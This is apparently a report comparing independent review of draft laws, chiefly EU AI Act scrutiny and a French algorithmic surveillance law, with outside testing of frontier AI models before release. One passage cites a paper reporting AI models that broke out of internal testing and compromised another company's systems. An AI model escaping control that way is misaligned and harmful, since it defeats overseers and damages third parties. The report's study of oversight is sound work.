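# Independent assessment of AI laws before enactment and AI models before release

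## What is assessed, by whom, and how influence can be measured

Before a legislature votes on a proposed law, a body that did not write it often examines the text or the evidence behind it. This is called pre-enactment assessment. In pre-release assessment, the equivalent for artificial intelligence, a company lets an outside organisation test its new model before the public can use it. Pre-release assessment mostly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time.

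Some examining bodies can stop a bill or the release of a model, but many can only advise. A ministry may lawfully ignore their opinion, and a company may lawfully release a model that did badly in their tests. Still, ministries do rewrite bills after critical opinions, and developers do add safeguards after bad test results. It is hard to tell whether they do so because of the advice.

### From draft to statute, from training to release

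A bill usually starts in a ministry or, for EU law, in the European Commission, the EU's executive. Officials define a problem, compare ways of dealing with it and write up the comparison in an impact assessment. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews these assessments for the British government, explains in *The case for independent scrutiny of impact assessments* (2021) that they give a proposal's objectives and the costs, benefits and risks of different ways of reaching them, including ways that need no regulation. Ministers then approve the draft, parliament debates and amends it, and in some countries a court can examine the finished text before it takes effect.

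An outside body can assess a law at almost any point on this path. It can check the impact assessment while the draft is still inside government, advise a parliamentary committee, estimate the bill's cost before a vote, or compare the final text with the constitution. The OECD's *Foundations and general trends in better regulation* (2025) reports that in 22 of the EU's 27 member states, a government body outside the drafting ministry reviews the quality of impact assessments for primary laws. Later changes get less attention. The Council and the European Parliament do not typically assess the effects of their own amendments to the Commission's proposals. A favourable opinion on a draft is therefore weak evidence about the enacted law.

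A model's path to release is less orderly. The developer trains it on a very large amount of data, shapes its behaviour with further training, lets its own staff use it, and at some point releases it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies, says that developers' safety frameworks typically include two checks during this process. A capability assessment tests whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, for instance by giving substantial help with building a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, and a mitigation assessment checks whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can take part in both by checking the developer's own tests, running different ones, or providing expertise that the developer lacks.

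Release is a less natural point for assessment than enactment, because a statute stays the same until someone amends it, whereas a developer may alter a model within weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes existing outside assessments as one-off snapshots and proposes reviews tied to training runs and incidents as well as to releases. A model can also do damage before any release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI models that broke out of internal testing and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It proposes placing evaluators in the developer's offices to examine how the company uses and monitors its own models. Pre-release testing through an external connection would miss most of this activity.

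### What the examiners ask

Assessors of a proposed law ask whether it will achieve its aims, how much it will cost and who will pay, and whether it interferes with privacy, equality or free expression more than its purpose can justify. Economists, budget analysts and lawyers tend to answer these questions separately, and a bill can do well on one and badly on another. The answers about effects and costs are forecasts, because a law cannot be tested in a laboratory before it is enacted. They are also limited by the range of options that officials considered. The OECD reports in *Identifying challenges and exploring solutions* that just five EU states require officials to identify several non-regulatory alternatives, and that only a minority let an oversight body send back an assessment because it neglected the alternatives.

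Evaluators assess what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold against someone trying to get around them, and how it tends to behave when nobody has asked for anything harmful (whether it deceives its users, for example). They have an advantage over economists assessing a proposed law, because the model already exists and they can run it.

The advantage is smaller than it looks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that capability tests measure what a model can do and do not directly measure the risk it poses. A high score on a test of pathogen knowledge, for example, may reflect an ability to help build a weapon or just a grasp of ordinary microbiology. Evaluators may also underestimate a model by giving it less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Success in a test is therefore stronger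 evidence than failure, since a model that carries out a cyberattack in a realistic test is capable of that attack, while one that fails may have been limited by the test.

### A scale from advice to binding review

What happens after an adverse finding varies a good deal, and the differences fit on a rough scale.

| Position on the scale | What an adverse finding does | For a bill | For a model |
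|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | Nothing, in law | The legislature may pass the bill unchanged | The developer may release the model unchanged |
| Advice with a procedural consequence | Adds a step without deciding the outcome | The ministry must revise its impact assessment and resubmit it | The developer must publish a reply |
| Binding review | Prevents or suspends enactment or release | A court blocks a clause | A regulator withholds authorisation |

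The top two rows cover non-binding assessment. The middle row includes a wide range of arrangements. The OECD counts 11 EU states in which an oversight body can return an inadequate impact assessment for revision. The row also includes "comply or explain" duties, under which the recipient must either follow the advice or publish reasons for not following it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that AI developers do something similar by publishing a follow-up report that states which recommendations they will adopt and how. If a company publishes such a report by choice, the assessment is still advice alone, because a procedural consequence has to be compulsory.

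*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a binding form of assessment, in which regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether a developer may deploy a high-risk model. If the tests did not show acceptable safety, the regulator could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training.

The scale ranks legal powers, and influence in practice may not follow the same order. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the Commission's draft impact assessments, and on paper its power is procedural. Yet *Meet the critics* (Senninger and Blom‐Hansen, 2021) notes that a proposal cannot proceed through the Commission's internal process without the Board's approval. Brigitte Pircher, a political scientist at Linnaeus University in Sweden, goes further and says that the Board has a veto position in practice. A government in a hurry may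 treat a compulsory second round of review as a refusal. Conversely, a regulator with the power to refuse may hardly ever use it.

### Independent of whom, and in what respect

Nearly every examining body describes itself as independent, but a body can be independent in one sense and not in others. Independence of appointment depends on who can choose and remove the examiners. Independence of funding depends on who pays now and who will decide on next year's funding. Independence of access depends on who controls what the examiners may see, how long they have and what they may publish.

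The Scrutiny Board shows why it helps to distinguish independent judgment from institutional separation. The European Commission has called the Board both "independent" and "an internal quality control mechanism" in a single sentence. Senninger and Blom‐Hansen call it "semi-independent". The Commission's two descriptions are compatible if the Board can form its own view of a draft while remaining part of the institution whose drafts it reviews.

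Assessors of AI models can depend on the developer in all three ways. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier research on audits that were called "external" even though the developer had chosen and paid the assessor, had set the scope, and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. A rule that payment must not depend on the findings solves only part of the problem because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, an auditor may still suspect that the next contract or continued access depends on a favourable report. Other industries treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies about 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist evaluator might struggle to stay under such a limit.

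Charitable funding avoids the conflict of interest, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes it as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund instead. Each evaluator would then depend less on a single client, though the industry would still be paying.

Public money doesn't settle the matter either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, doesn't need developers' fees, but it tests models by agreement, so it needs developers' cooperation to see them early. Access may be the scarcest of the three. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access to models than ordinary customers did. The evidence that Ziosi and colleagues review suggests that testing with so little access tends to miss risks. An evaluator with no financial conflicts but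 limited access can therefore produce a reassuring report that is worth very little.

### Why follow advice that one may ignore?

Non-binding advice can work in at least four ways. The simplest is by supplying information. A developer may not know about a flaw, or how bad it is, and would rather fix it. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says the purpose of its work is to give decision-makers the most comprehensive and reliable information possible.

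Advice also gives opponents an argument, provided it is published. An opposition politician is harder to dismiss when quoting an official finding that a bill's cost estimates are flawed than when simply objecting to the bill, and a journalist can use a test report in the same way. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes the related point that clear reporting lets regulators, other companies and consumers compare systems and make their own decisions about deployment and oversight.

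Procedure can also give advice influence. If a negative opinion means another round of drafting, a ministry with a tight timetable may fix the problem just to save time. Finally, when a body close to government criticises a model, the developer may reasonably take it as a sign that a regulator or legislator will act later if nothing changes.

A simple rule puts most of this together. A developer follows advice when

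D + p1·R + p2·L > C

where D is the developer's own benefit from fixing the flaw, p1 the chance of public criticism if it leaves the flaw alone, R the cost of that criticism, p2 the chance of government intervention, L the cost of that intervention, and C the cost of making the change, including any delay to the release.

Suppose D = 0, p1 = 0.2, R = 20, L = 50 and C = 10. These numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Expected criticism contributes 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the chance of intervention, p2, is 0.05, it contributes 2.5, and the developer ignores the advice because the total of 6.5 is less than C. If p2 is 0.2, it contributes 10, and the developer follows the advice because the total of 14 is greater than C. The developer's decision switches at p2 = 0.12, even though the evaluator's findings and legal powers stay the same and only the developer's expectation about the government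 changes.

With the same figures, if the report stays private and p1 falls to zero, the left side is exactly 10 even with p2 at 0.2, which is not enough for the developer to make the change. But information alone can be enough. With p2 back at 0.05 and the report public, the developer makes the change once it believes the fix is worth more than 3.5 to itself.

The rule is crude because it treats p1 and p2 as separate, although public criticism probably makes intervention more likely. It also treats a company as a single decision-maker, although people in the company may disagree about all six quantities. It has no term for a compulsory procedural step, but one could add the burden of completing that step to the left side. With those reservations, the rule also applies to legislation. For a ministry, R is political embarrassment and L is the harm from a court striking down the law.

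### Counting revisions

Counting how often a revision followed criticism can greatly overstate a reviewing body's influence, because officials also revise drafts for other reasons, such as when ministers change their minds, lobbyists complain or someone finds a mistake. Suppose the body reviews 100 drafts and criticises 40, and officials then revise 30 of those 40. This gives a success rate of 75 per cent. But if officials would have revised 20 of the 30 anyway, the body's opinions changed only 10 drafts, a quarter of those it criticised.

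The 20 is the counterfactual, the number of criticised drafts that would have been revised without the assessment, and nobody can observe it directly. One estimate comes from the 60 drafts that were not criticised. If drafters revised half of those, the estimate is half of the 40 criticised drafts, or 20. But the two groups differ. Reviewers criticise the worse drafts, which other people were probably also complaining about, so the true figure could well be higher than 20 and the effect of the opinions smaller than 10.

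Senninger and Blom‐Hansen studied 673 opinions of the Scrutiny Board and compared almost 100 draft proposals with their final versions, concluding that the Commission's departments take the Board seriously. Such a comparison is much better evidence than a bare count because it can show whether the text changed where the reviewer had asked for changes. It cannot rule out that a minister or a trade association pressed for the same changes. It also matters which document changed, because a ministry can expand an impact assessment without changing the bill.

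Less evidence is available for models than for laws. Outsiders rarely see the version the evaluator tested, so they cannot compare it with the version the company released. Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes do not even name the evaluators they used.

A count of revisions can also understate a reviewer's influence. Drafters who expect an examination may fix problems before it starts, and the reviewer's files don't record this anticipation effect. Suppose that drafters removed a flaw from 15 of the 60 uncriticised drafts because they knew the reviewer would find it. The review process then changed 25 drafts, although the reviewer's opinions changed only 10. In the extreme case, a reviewer whom everybody takes seriously would have nothing left to criticise, and the count would show no influence at all.

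Changes made in anticipation of review do not always improve the work. Authors can learn what a reviewer looks for and supply it without changing anything of substance, and developers can train a model to do well on tests they know are coming. To detect the effects of anticipation, whether or not it improves the work, one would want to compare work from before the reviewing body existed with work from after. This is seldom easy. For example, the Commission created the Scrutiny Board in 2015 as part of a larger reform that also introduced a new portal for public consultation, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the Board's effects with the portal's.

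## The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board and the AI Act

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board has nine full-time members. According to the European Commission's web page *What it does*, the chair is a Commission director-general (the rank of official who runs a department), four members are other senior Commission officials, and four are experts the Commission recruits from outside. Members serve three years, or up to four in exceptional circumstances, and cannot serve a second term. Displeasing a department therefore cannot harm a member's chances of reappointment, although an official who returns to the Commission afterwards may end up working for one.

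The members read draft impact assessments, along with some evaluations of existing laws. They judge whether the evidence is good enough for the College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leaders, to make a decision. They do not judge the policy itself. A department needs an opinion of "positive" or "positive with reservations" to put its proposal forward for adoption. A "negative" opinion may reduce the department's political support, and it delays the proposal because the department must revise the assessment and resubmit it. If the Board rejects the assessment again, only the vice-president for interinstitutional relations and foresight can bring the initiative to the College, which can overrule the Board and go ahead.

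The Commission publishes the Board's opinions only after adopting the proposal. Lobbyists and members of parliament normally can't quote a bad opinion against officials who are still drafting, so the pressure on the department comes from inside the Commission.

### The AI Act's impact assessment

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) received the draft assessment for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, on 18 November 2020. It discussed the draft on 16 December and gave a negative opinion with three main objections.

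One concerned liability. The Commission was also preparing rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm. The two laws could partly replace each other, since a company that expects to pay for damage already has a reason to be careful. The Board wanted officials to explain which problems each law would deal with, and why. (When the liability rules had their own review, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2022) gave them the middle grade, "positive with reservations".)

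The Board also found that officials had compared legal forms for the new rules but written too little about what the rules would contain. The draft would have banned four uses of AI and set obligations for "high-risk" systems. The Board asked why officials had picked those four uses, how they had drawn up the high-risk list, and how anyone could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, unpredictable and always changing. It wanted to see alternatives to the bans, the list and the obligations, because these were the choices politicians would have to make.

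The Board's remaining objection was that the fixed costs of compliance might keep small companies out of the market, even with the relief officials already planned for them. It also asked officials to consider whether companies would develop some high-risk applications outside Europe instead.

Officials resubmitted the assessment on 23 February 2021, just under ten weeks after the meeting, and the Board approved it in an opinion dated 22 March. The Board praised "substantial changes and significant improvements" but was still unhappy with the cost estimates, because officials had not given sources for their figures and some figures departed from the study meant to support them. The table attached to the opinion puts the direct cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application and the cost of verifying compliance at another €3,000 to €7,500. The initial total is therefore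 €9,000 to €14,500, excluding annual costs and audits. The table gives no figure for the benefits.

Most of the criticism concerned the justification for the law. Only some of it could have led officials to rewrite the law itself.

| Criticism in December 2020 | Position in March 2021 | What an answer would change |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear relation to the liability rules | Officials had clarified it | The justification |
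| Too little on the content of the options | Officials had clarified it | The justification, unless a new option proved better |
| No firm basis for the four bans or the high-risk list | The Board did not raise it again | The justification, or the law if officials redrew the bans or the list |
| Costs might shut out small companies | Still open | The justification, or the law if officials added relief |

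The European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, together with its *Impact Assessment* (2021). The proposal still contained four bans, so the Board's question about how officials had chosen them did not change their number, though it may have affected their wording. By March, the help for small companies included lower fees for conformity assessments (the checks that a system meets the rules), advice, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. Some of this help may have been a concession to the Board, but at least some came before its criticism, because the Board had already mentioned "foreseen mitigating measures" in December. The two opinions are good evidence that the Board changed the impact assessment, but only weak evidence that it changed the bill.

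Even the changes to the assessment were not all a response to the negative opinion. In December the Board acknowledged that officials had sent extra information before the meeting and had promised revisions, so some of the work was under way before the Board gave its grade, perhaps because officials expected a negative one.

### A proposal that failed twice

The AI Act's impact assessment passed on its second attempt, so the rule about repeated failure never applied to it, but the rule did apply to a more recent proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act. This act aims to expand European computing capacity and make sensitive public services less dependent on foreign cloud providers. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026) discussed its impact assessment in January 2026 and rejected it, partly because the ratios of benefits to costs were "not plausible". Officials sent a new version on 25 February,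 and the Board rejected that too. It found the main measures too vague to assess and the benefits apparently too high. Officials had admitted that some of their assumptions were arbitrary, and the Board thought these assumptions were driving the results.

The Board said this opinion was "as a rule, final" and told the department that it could seek political guidance on whether and on what conditions to continue. The department presumably got permission, because it submitted another version on 30 April, which the Board approved.

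This case gives better reason than the AI Act to think that the Board's criticism can affect the content of a proposal. When it reviewed the February version, the Board noted changes to the objectives and the measures. When it approved the April version, it asked why officials had set a dependency threshold at 50 per cent, a much narrower complaint than being unable to tell what the measures were. Officials usually firm up a proposal as adoption approaches, and the political guidance may have required changes of its own, so the changes can't all be attributed to the Board. Still, officials cannot estimate the cost of a measure until they have decided what it is, so a demand for better cost estimates can change the law.

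### Rules that the Board never examined

The Board has no role once a proposal has gone to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Changes to the AI Act began early. *Regulating AI in Europe* (Edwards, 2022) was already discussing a draft Council position less than a year after the Commission published its proposal. Parliament and Council later added rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months after the proposal.

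The original assessment was a poor basis for judging this addition. Officials had estimated compliance costs per application, which makes sense for a company that builds a system for one high-risk use, such as screening job applicants. But a general-purpose model has no single application. One developer trains it and thousands of other companies may build products on it, so legislators need to know how much testing the developer can reasonably do and how to divide the duties between the developer and those companies. The Board's two opinions addressed neither question.

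Parliament and the Council could have done this work themselves. In a 2016 agreement, they undertook to assess the effects of their substantial amendments when they considered it appropriate and necessary. According to the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), Parliament used to assess some of its amendments but has stopped, and the Council has never assessed any. The Commission is not neutral on this, since the amendments change its own proposals. It now wants the three institutions to agree on what counts as a substantial amendment. Whichever institution proposed one would then estimate its costs and savings using a simple method. The plan does not require the Board or any other outside body to check these estimates.

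### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act through a Digital Omnibus on AI (Pingen, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*). In EU usage, an omnibus is a single law that amends several others. The resulting changes have been in force since July 2026.

The Commission prepared this proposal differently from the original Act. In *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Alberto Alemanno writes that the Commission used urgency procedures to adopt its 2025 omnibus packages, which covered digital rights among other fields, without standard impact assessments or public consultation. RegWatchEurope, a network of national bodies that scrutinise regulation, also found no Commission impact assessments for the first six packages, which did not include the digital one. The Board therefore had no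 impact assessment to grade. The omission is awkward because the proposal is meant to reduce burdens on companies, and the Board had complained in 2021 that it could not tell how officials had estimated those burdens.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has examined three other cases in which the Commission cited urgency, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy. Her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) concluded that the procedural failings, taken together, amounted to maladministration. The Commission's rules allowed it to skip steps in urgent cases but did not define urgency. It had justified the urgency by citing changing political priorities in one case, geopolitical trends in another and social protests in the third. In the sustainability case, it gave its own departments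 less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft.

The Ombudsman's recommendations were not binding. The Commission agreed to keep records of exemptions, explain them publicly and consider clearer criteria for urgency. Verfassungsblog notes that it did not withdraw or revise the proposals she had criticised. The criteria it published in April 2026 included "political context creating a need for urgent action", which she considered too vague. The Commission also promised to publish its evidence within three months of adopting an urgent proposal. She pointed out that this may be too late to inform the debate if Parliament and Council move quickly. Her inquiry may well improve the Commission's documentation, but the Commission still decides what is urgent.

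The April 2026 reform also changed the Board's powers. The European Commission said the Board would keep grading assessments for major proposals. It would issue recommendations without a grade for urgent proposals and for "targeted" ones that do not significantly alter the objectives of existing law. The Commission presents this as wider scrutiny, since the Board will see proposals that would previously have bypassed it. Alemanno regards it as a downgrade, because the Commission decides which proposals count as targeted and the Board cannot review whether a proposal is urgent.

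A proposed omnibus on taxation gives some support to both. The Commission's president decided on 28 April that the Board would not grade omnibuses, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026) met the next day to discuss this one. It asked for "substantial improvements" because officials had not analysed the problem behind some of the measures, clearly justified their range of options or properly supported their estimates of costs and benefits. The Board had sent the AI Act's assessment back for rather similar faults. It wrote then that the department "must" revise and resubmit, but in the tax case it wrote only that the department "should" revise, and it required no second review. The tax omnibus therefore received more scrutiny than the digital omnibus, but officials could ignore the Board's criticism much more easily than they could with the AI Act.

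The digital omnibus received expert advice after the Commission proposed it. On 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion. They supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply, provided this did not weaken fundamental rights. According to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation*, they wanted companies to process sensitive personal data for detecting bias only where strictly necessary. They also wanted providers to keep registering systems they classify as not high-risk, and companies to remain responsible for their staff's understanding of AI.

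These recommendations were only advice, and their influence is particularly hard to isolate because each was to keep a requirement that the Act already contained. Parliament or the Council could do so just by rejecting part of the Commission's proposal, for reasons unrelated to the opinion. If the authorities had recommended something new and unusual, its appearance in the final text would be much stronger evidence of their influence.

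### How departments respond

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board examined 50 impact assessments and eight evaluations of existing laws in 2023, according to its *RSB Annual Report 2023*. The quality of the impact assessments did not decline, but negative opinions on evaluations increased. A department must resubmit an impact assessment that receives a negative opinion, whereas it can publish an evaluation despite one, and resubmission is voluntary. The difference in quality is consistent with officials working harder when resubmission is compulsory. But with only eight evaluations, a couple of weak ones could have produced it.

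The study by Senninger and Blom‐Hansen covers far more cases. They analysed the 673 opinions with machine learning and quantitative text analysis, and describe the Board as an "active watchdog". These methods can pick up patterns that nobody would notice by reading a few files. They are less good at measuring how much a change matters, since moving a threshold from 50 to 40 per cent changes one number but might affect hundreds of companies. Any study that relies on published opinions is also likely to miss proposals that the Commission abandoned after a bad review, because opinions are published only after a proposal is adopted. The abandoned proposals may be the cases in which the Board mattered most.

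Brigitte Pircher, the political scientist who attributes a veto position to the Board, worked from a smaller number of cases. For LobbyControl's *The EU's Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board* (2023), she reviewed earlier research and the Board's activities from 2015 to 2022, then described what critics had said about the Board in selected legislative disputes. One dispute, over the directive on companies' responsibility for harm in their supply chains, had raised concerns that the Board might favour large industries. Selected disputes can show how the Board might tilt a law, but not how often it does. The sponsors also had a point of view. Linnaeus University's project page, *The EU’s Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, lists LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns against undue corporate influence, and the Chamber of Labour in Vienna, which represents employees.

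### Whose board is it?

Critics agree that the Board is not independent enough but disagree about who influences it. Table.Media's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board* (2022) reported that members of the European Parliament suspected hidden political influence behind its treatment of the supply-chain law. Pircher worries more about outside interests. In 2023 a non-governmental organisation complained to the Ombudsman about the Board's composition and its dealings with interest representatives.

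The European Commission has replied that the Board examines every draft against the same published guidelines, and that its members are chosen for their analytical ability and their knowledge of how to prepare legislation. They are not supposed to be specialists in any policy field, because the departments provide that expertise. Although this is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that members favour particular policies, it also reveals a limitation in technical fields. The Board could ask how officials would identify high-risk AI systems, but it was not designed to judge whether their answer was right.

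The European Ombudsman closed the complaint in September 2024. The formal outcome in her *Decision on the composition of the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board* (2024) was that no further inquiries were justified. This did not necessarily clear the Board, since she closed the urgency cases with the same wording after finding maladministration.

The Board seems willing to challenge the Commission on AI. It rejected the draft impact assessment for the AI Act and twice rejected the one for the Cloud and AI Development Act, although the Commission wanted both laws. Its weakness is that it does not control its own remit. The Commission kept the 2025 omnibuses away from the Board by preparing no impact assessment, and in April 2026 the Commission's president removed the grade from omnibuses by a decision that took effect within a day.

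## Advice and binding review of one French law on algorithmic video surveillance

The French government is less free than the European Commission to avoid outside advice. It must send every bill for advice to the Conseil d'État (Council of State), which is also the country's highest administrative court. It must also consult the CNIL, the national data protection authority, on many questions of personal data. It may ignore both opinions. Once Parliament has adopted a law, however, members of parliament can refer it to the Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council), which can strike out any part it finds unconstitutional before the law takes effect.

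All three bodies examined a 2023 law on the Paris Olympics and Paralympics. One article allowed the police and other services to try out software that checked live images from surveillance cameras and drones for signs of terrorism or serious danger to people. The government's examples of such signs were weapons, suspicious packages, people in prohibited areas and unusual crowd movements. The software could not use facial recognition or other biometric data, and an officer would decide what to do about each alert.

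### The advice that came before the bill

Legal advice was one reason the law includes this article. Some officials and lawyers had thought that the existing rules on surveillance cameras already covered such software, as long as it served the same purposes as the cameras. Canayer (2023), in *Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, the report of the Senate's law committee, writes that the Conseil d'État apparently rejected this view in October 2021, concluding that using AI on images of public places needed explicit legislation, even without biometric data. Canayer, the senator in charge of the bill, never received a copy of the unpublished opinion. The CNIL took the same position publicly in July 2022.

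The government followed this advice, though it could also have complied by not using the software. The advisers had said what the police would need to use it lawfully and left politicians to decide whether to use it. In May 2022, the same Senate committee had already recommended a trial, so the advice probably better explains why the government went to Parliament than why it wanted the software.

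### Two opinions in December 2022

The government sent its draft to the Conseil d'État on 22 November 2022 and amended it three times by 8 December. The CNIL adopted its own opinion that day, according to Loukili's *La sécurité et l'intelligence artificielle* (2024). Vie publique's *Sécurité des JO 2024 de Paris* (2023) reports that the CNIL welcomed the government's decision to take up some of its observations but still had reservations about individual liberties. Because the draft changed during both reviews, it is hard to tell which changes the CNIL prompted.

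The influence of the other adviser, the Conseil d'État, is easier to trace, because its *Avis sur un projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2022) proposed specific amendments on 15 December and the government introduced its bill a week later. The table compares the main recommendations with the bill, as printed in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2022), and with the law Parliament adopted. The first four recommendations concern the surveillance software.

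| Recommendation of the Conseil d'État | Bill, December 2022 | Enacted law, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the software under human supervision at all times | Adopted | Adopted, with further duties to manage risks |
| Set standards for training data, record-keeping, testing, suppliers and shutting the software down | Adopted | Adopted |
| Fix the terms of an objective evaluation by decree | Adopted | Adopted |
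| Extend the experiment from December 2024 to June 2025 | Adopted | Adopted in part: it ended on 31 March 2025 |
| Limit the extra images that transport security staff may see to the "immediate surroundings" of stations and vehicles | Adopted | Adopted |
| Stop event organisers from admitting people whom the authorities have advised against | Adopted | Adopted |
| Drop a test for genetic manipulation in athletes | Ignored | Ignored |
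| Require athletes' consent to genetic tests | Ignored: athletes only had to be informed | Ignored in the text, but see below |
| Show in the title that the law is not only about the Games | Ignored | Adopted |

The end date is the best evidence that the opinion changed the bill. The government's draft ended the experiment in December 2024, less than four months after the Paralympics. The Conseil d'État suggested June 2025 to allow more time to learn from the results, and the bill set the end date at 30 June 2025. Although the Conseil d'État had been asked to protect civil liberties, its advice extended the surveillance experiment by six months. Parliament later cut the extension to three months.

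The bill's wording on evaluation is also very close to the opinion's. Both texts call for an "objective" and "multidisciplinary" evaluation in which the public and the officers concerned take part. However, the Conseil d'État had assumed that the CNIL would receive the evaluation report, while the government's bill sent it only to Parliament.

### What Parliament added

The Senate's law committee added the CNIL to the recipients and made many other changes to the article. It required each use of the software to be proportionate to its purpose, made training compulsory for the officers who would see the alerts, and told the interior ministry to inform the public about the experiment. It also replaced "artificial intelligence", which French law did not define, with "algorithmic processing".

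Its most important change may have been to let the CNIL enforce the whole article. As Canayer explains, some of the new safeguards, such as the rule that training data must be representative, did not come from general data protection law, so the CNIL could not have checked compliance with them without an express power. La Quadrature du Net (2024), a digital rights group, relied on this power in a complaint the following year.

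The CNIL also influenced a neighbouring article that updated the general rules on surveillance cameras. It told the committee that a decree should explain how people filmed could exercise their rights. The bill had provided for a decree without mentioning those rights, and the committee added them.

The article required the government to consult the CNIL on the decree authorising each system, and members of the National Assembly tried to give the CNIL more power at that stage. *Amendement n° CL364* (Regol, Iordanoff and Lucas, 2023) proposed adding one word, *conforme*, which would have obliged the government to follow the CNIL's opinion. Parliament rejected it, along with a weaker version, *Amendement n° 608* (Iordanoff, Regol and colleagues, 2023), which would have allowed the CNIL's president or any three of its members to go to the Conseil d'État if the government did not act on the opinion.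 The CNIL therefore gained the power to police the software once it was in use, but could still only advise on whether to authorise it.

The CNIL's advisory role also depends on being consulted. In *Réponses de Marie-Laure Denis au questionnaire*, the CNIL's president notes that the law does not require consultation on some bills that seriously affect privacy. For example, nobody consulted the CNIL on a provision about remotely activating electronic devices in criminal investigations, which was part of a November 2023 law.

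### The binding decision

Opposition deputies referred the adopted law to the Conseil constitutionnel on 17 April 2023. They argued that the experiment would last too long, that Parliament should have defined the events the software could detect instead of leaving that to a decree, and that detecting some of them would inevitably involve biometric data.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld the article, with one binding interpretation. Under the text, a prefect (the state's representative in a French department) who had authorised the software "may" suspend or end the authorisation if the conditions for it were no longer met. The judges held that this would violate the right to privacy unless it meant that the prefect must end the authorisation immediately. The word "may" had been in the bill from the start, and neither the Conseil d'État's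 opinion nor the Senate committee had objected to it. The interpretation has limited practical effect because an authorisation cannot last longer than a month without renewal.

The decision also required the government to make sure that the events listed in the decree could indicate a risk of terrorism or serious harm, and that software could detect them without biometric data.

The judges struck down only one article, which let the anti-doping agency exchange information with the financial intelligence unit. They did so on procedural grounds, because Parliament had added the article during the first reading and it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill. They expressed no view on whether the exchange itself was constitutional. The president promulgated the rest of the law on 19 May, according to Vie publique's *Loi du 19 mai 2023 jeux olympiques et paralympiques* (2023).

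The advisers and Parliament changed the surveillance article far more than the judges did. The judges upheld it "taking account of" its safeguards. They cited the permanent human control that the Conseil d'État had proposed, and the proportionality test, public information and risk management that the Senate committee had added. They might have been less lenient with the government's first draft.

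### Did the prospect of a ruling make the advice more persuasive?

The prospect of constitutional review clearly influenced Parliament. The Senate committee accepted the limit to "immediate surroundings" because constitutional case law allowed it, and refused to go further. In 2011 the Conseil constitutionnel had struck down provisions that would have allowed private companies to carry out general surveillance of public streets. The committee put its reasoning in writing, which is unusually good evidence that it anticipated constitutional review.

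The government's behaviour is less clear. Three of the recommendations in the table rested on an explicit constitutional objection, and the government adopted two of them, on transport staff and on event organisers. It ignored the third, although the Conseil d'État had warned that the bill risked being ruled unconstitutional if it allowed genetic testing without the athlete's express consent. The government also adopted all four recommendations on the surveillance software, and the Conseil d'État saw no constitutional obstacle to the amended text. The government may have made those amendments to obtain that clearance, or because they were sensible improvements that it could easily accept.

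The government also lost little by ignoring the warning about consent. The enacted law still required only that athletes be informed. The judges upheld this but told the authorities to provide the information in such a way that an athlete who chose to compete also consented to the tests. That gave the Conseil d'État part of what it had asked for, and the government kept its genetic tests. If ministers expect judges to repair a clause rather than remove it, they have less reason to heed a constitutional warning, because L in the rule given earlier (the harm from an adverse ruling) is small.

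The other dispute over genetic testing shows that advice can be more demanding than binding review. The Conseil d'État wanted to drop the test for genetic manipulation because the government had not shown that such manipulation was a real risk. The deputies quoted this opinion in their referral (Conseil constitutionnel, 2023). The Conseil constitutionnel replied that, given the state of scientific knowledge, it could not second-guess Parliament's choice unless it was manifestly inappropriate. By then Parliament had also made the tests permanent, although the Conseil d'État had examined them as a temporary measure for the Games.

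The Conseil d'État used the proposed EU AI Act as a framework for analysing the surveillance software, more than a year before the Act was final. When the deputies complained that Parliament had not followed the draft European rules, the Conseil constitutionnel declined to consider the point because it does not test laws against international agreements, and the rules were still being written.

### Safeguards or permission

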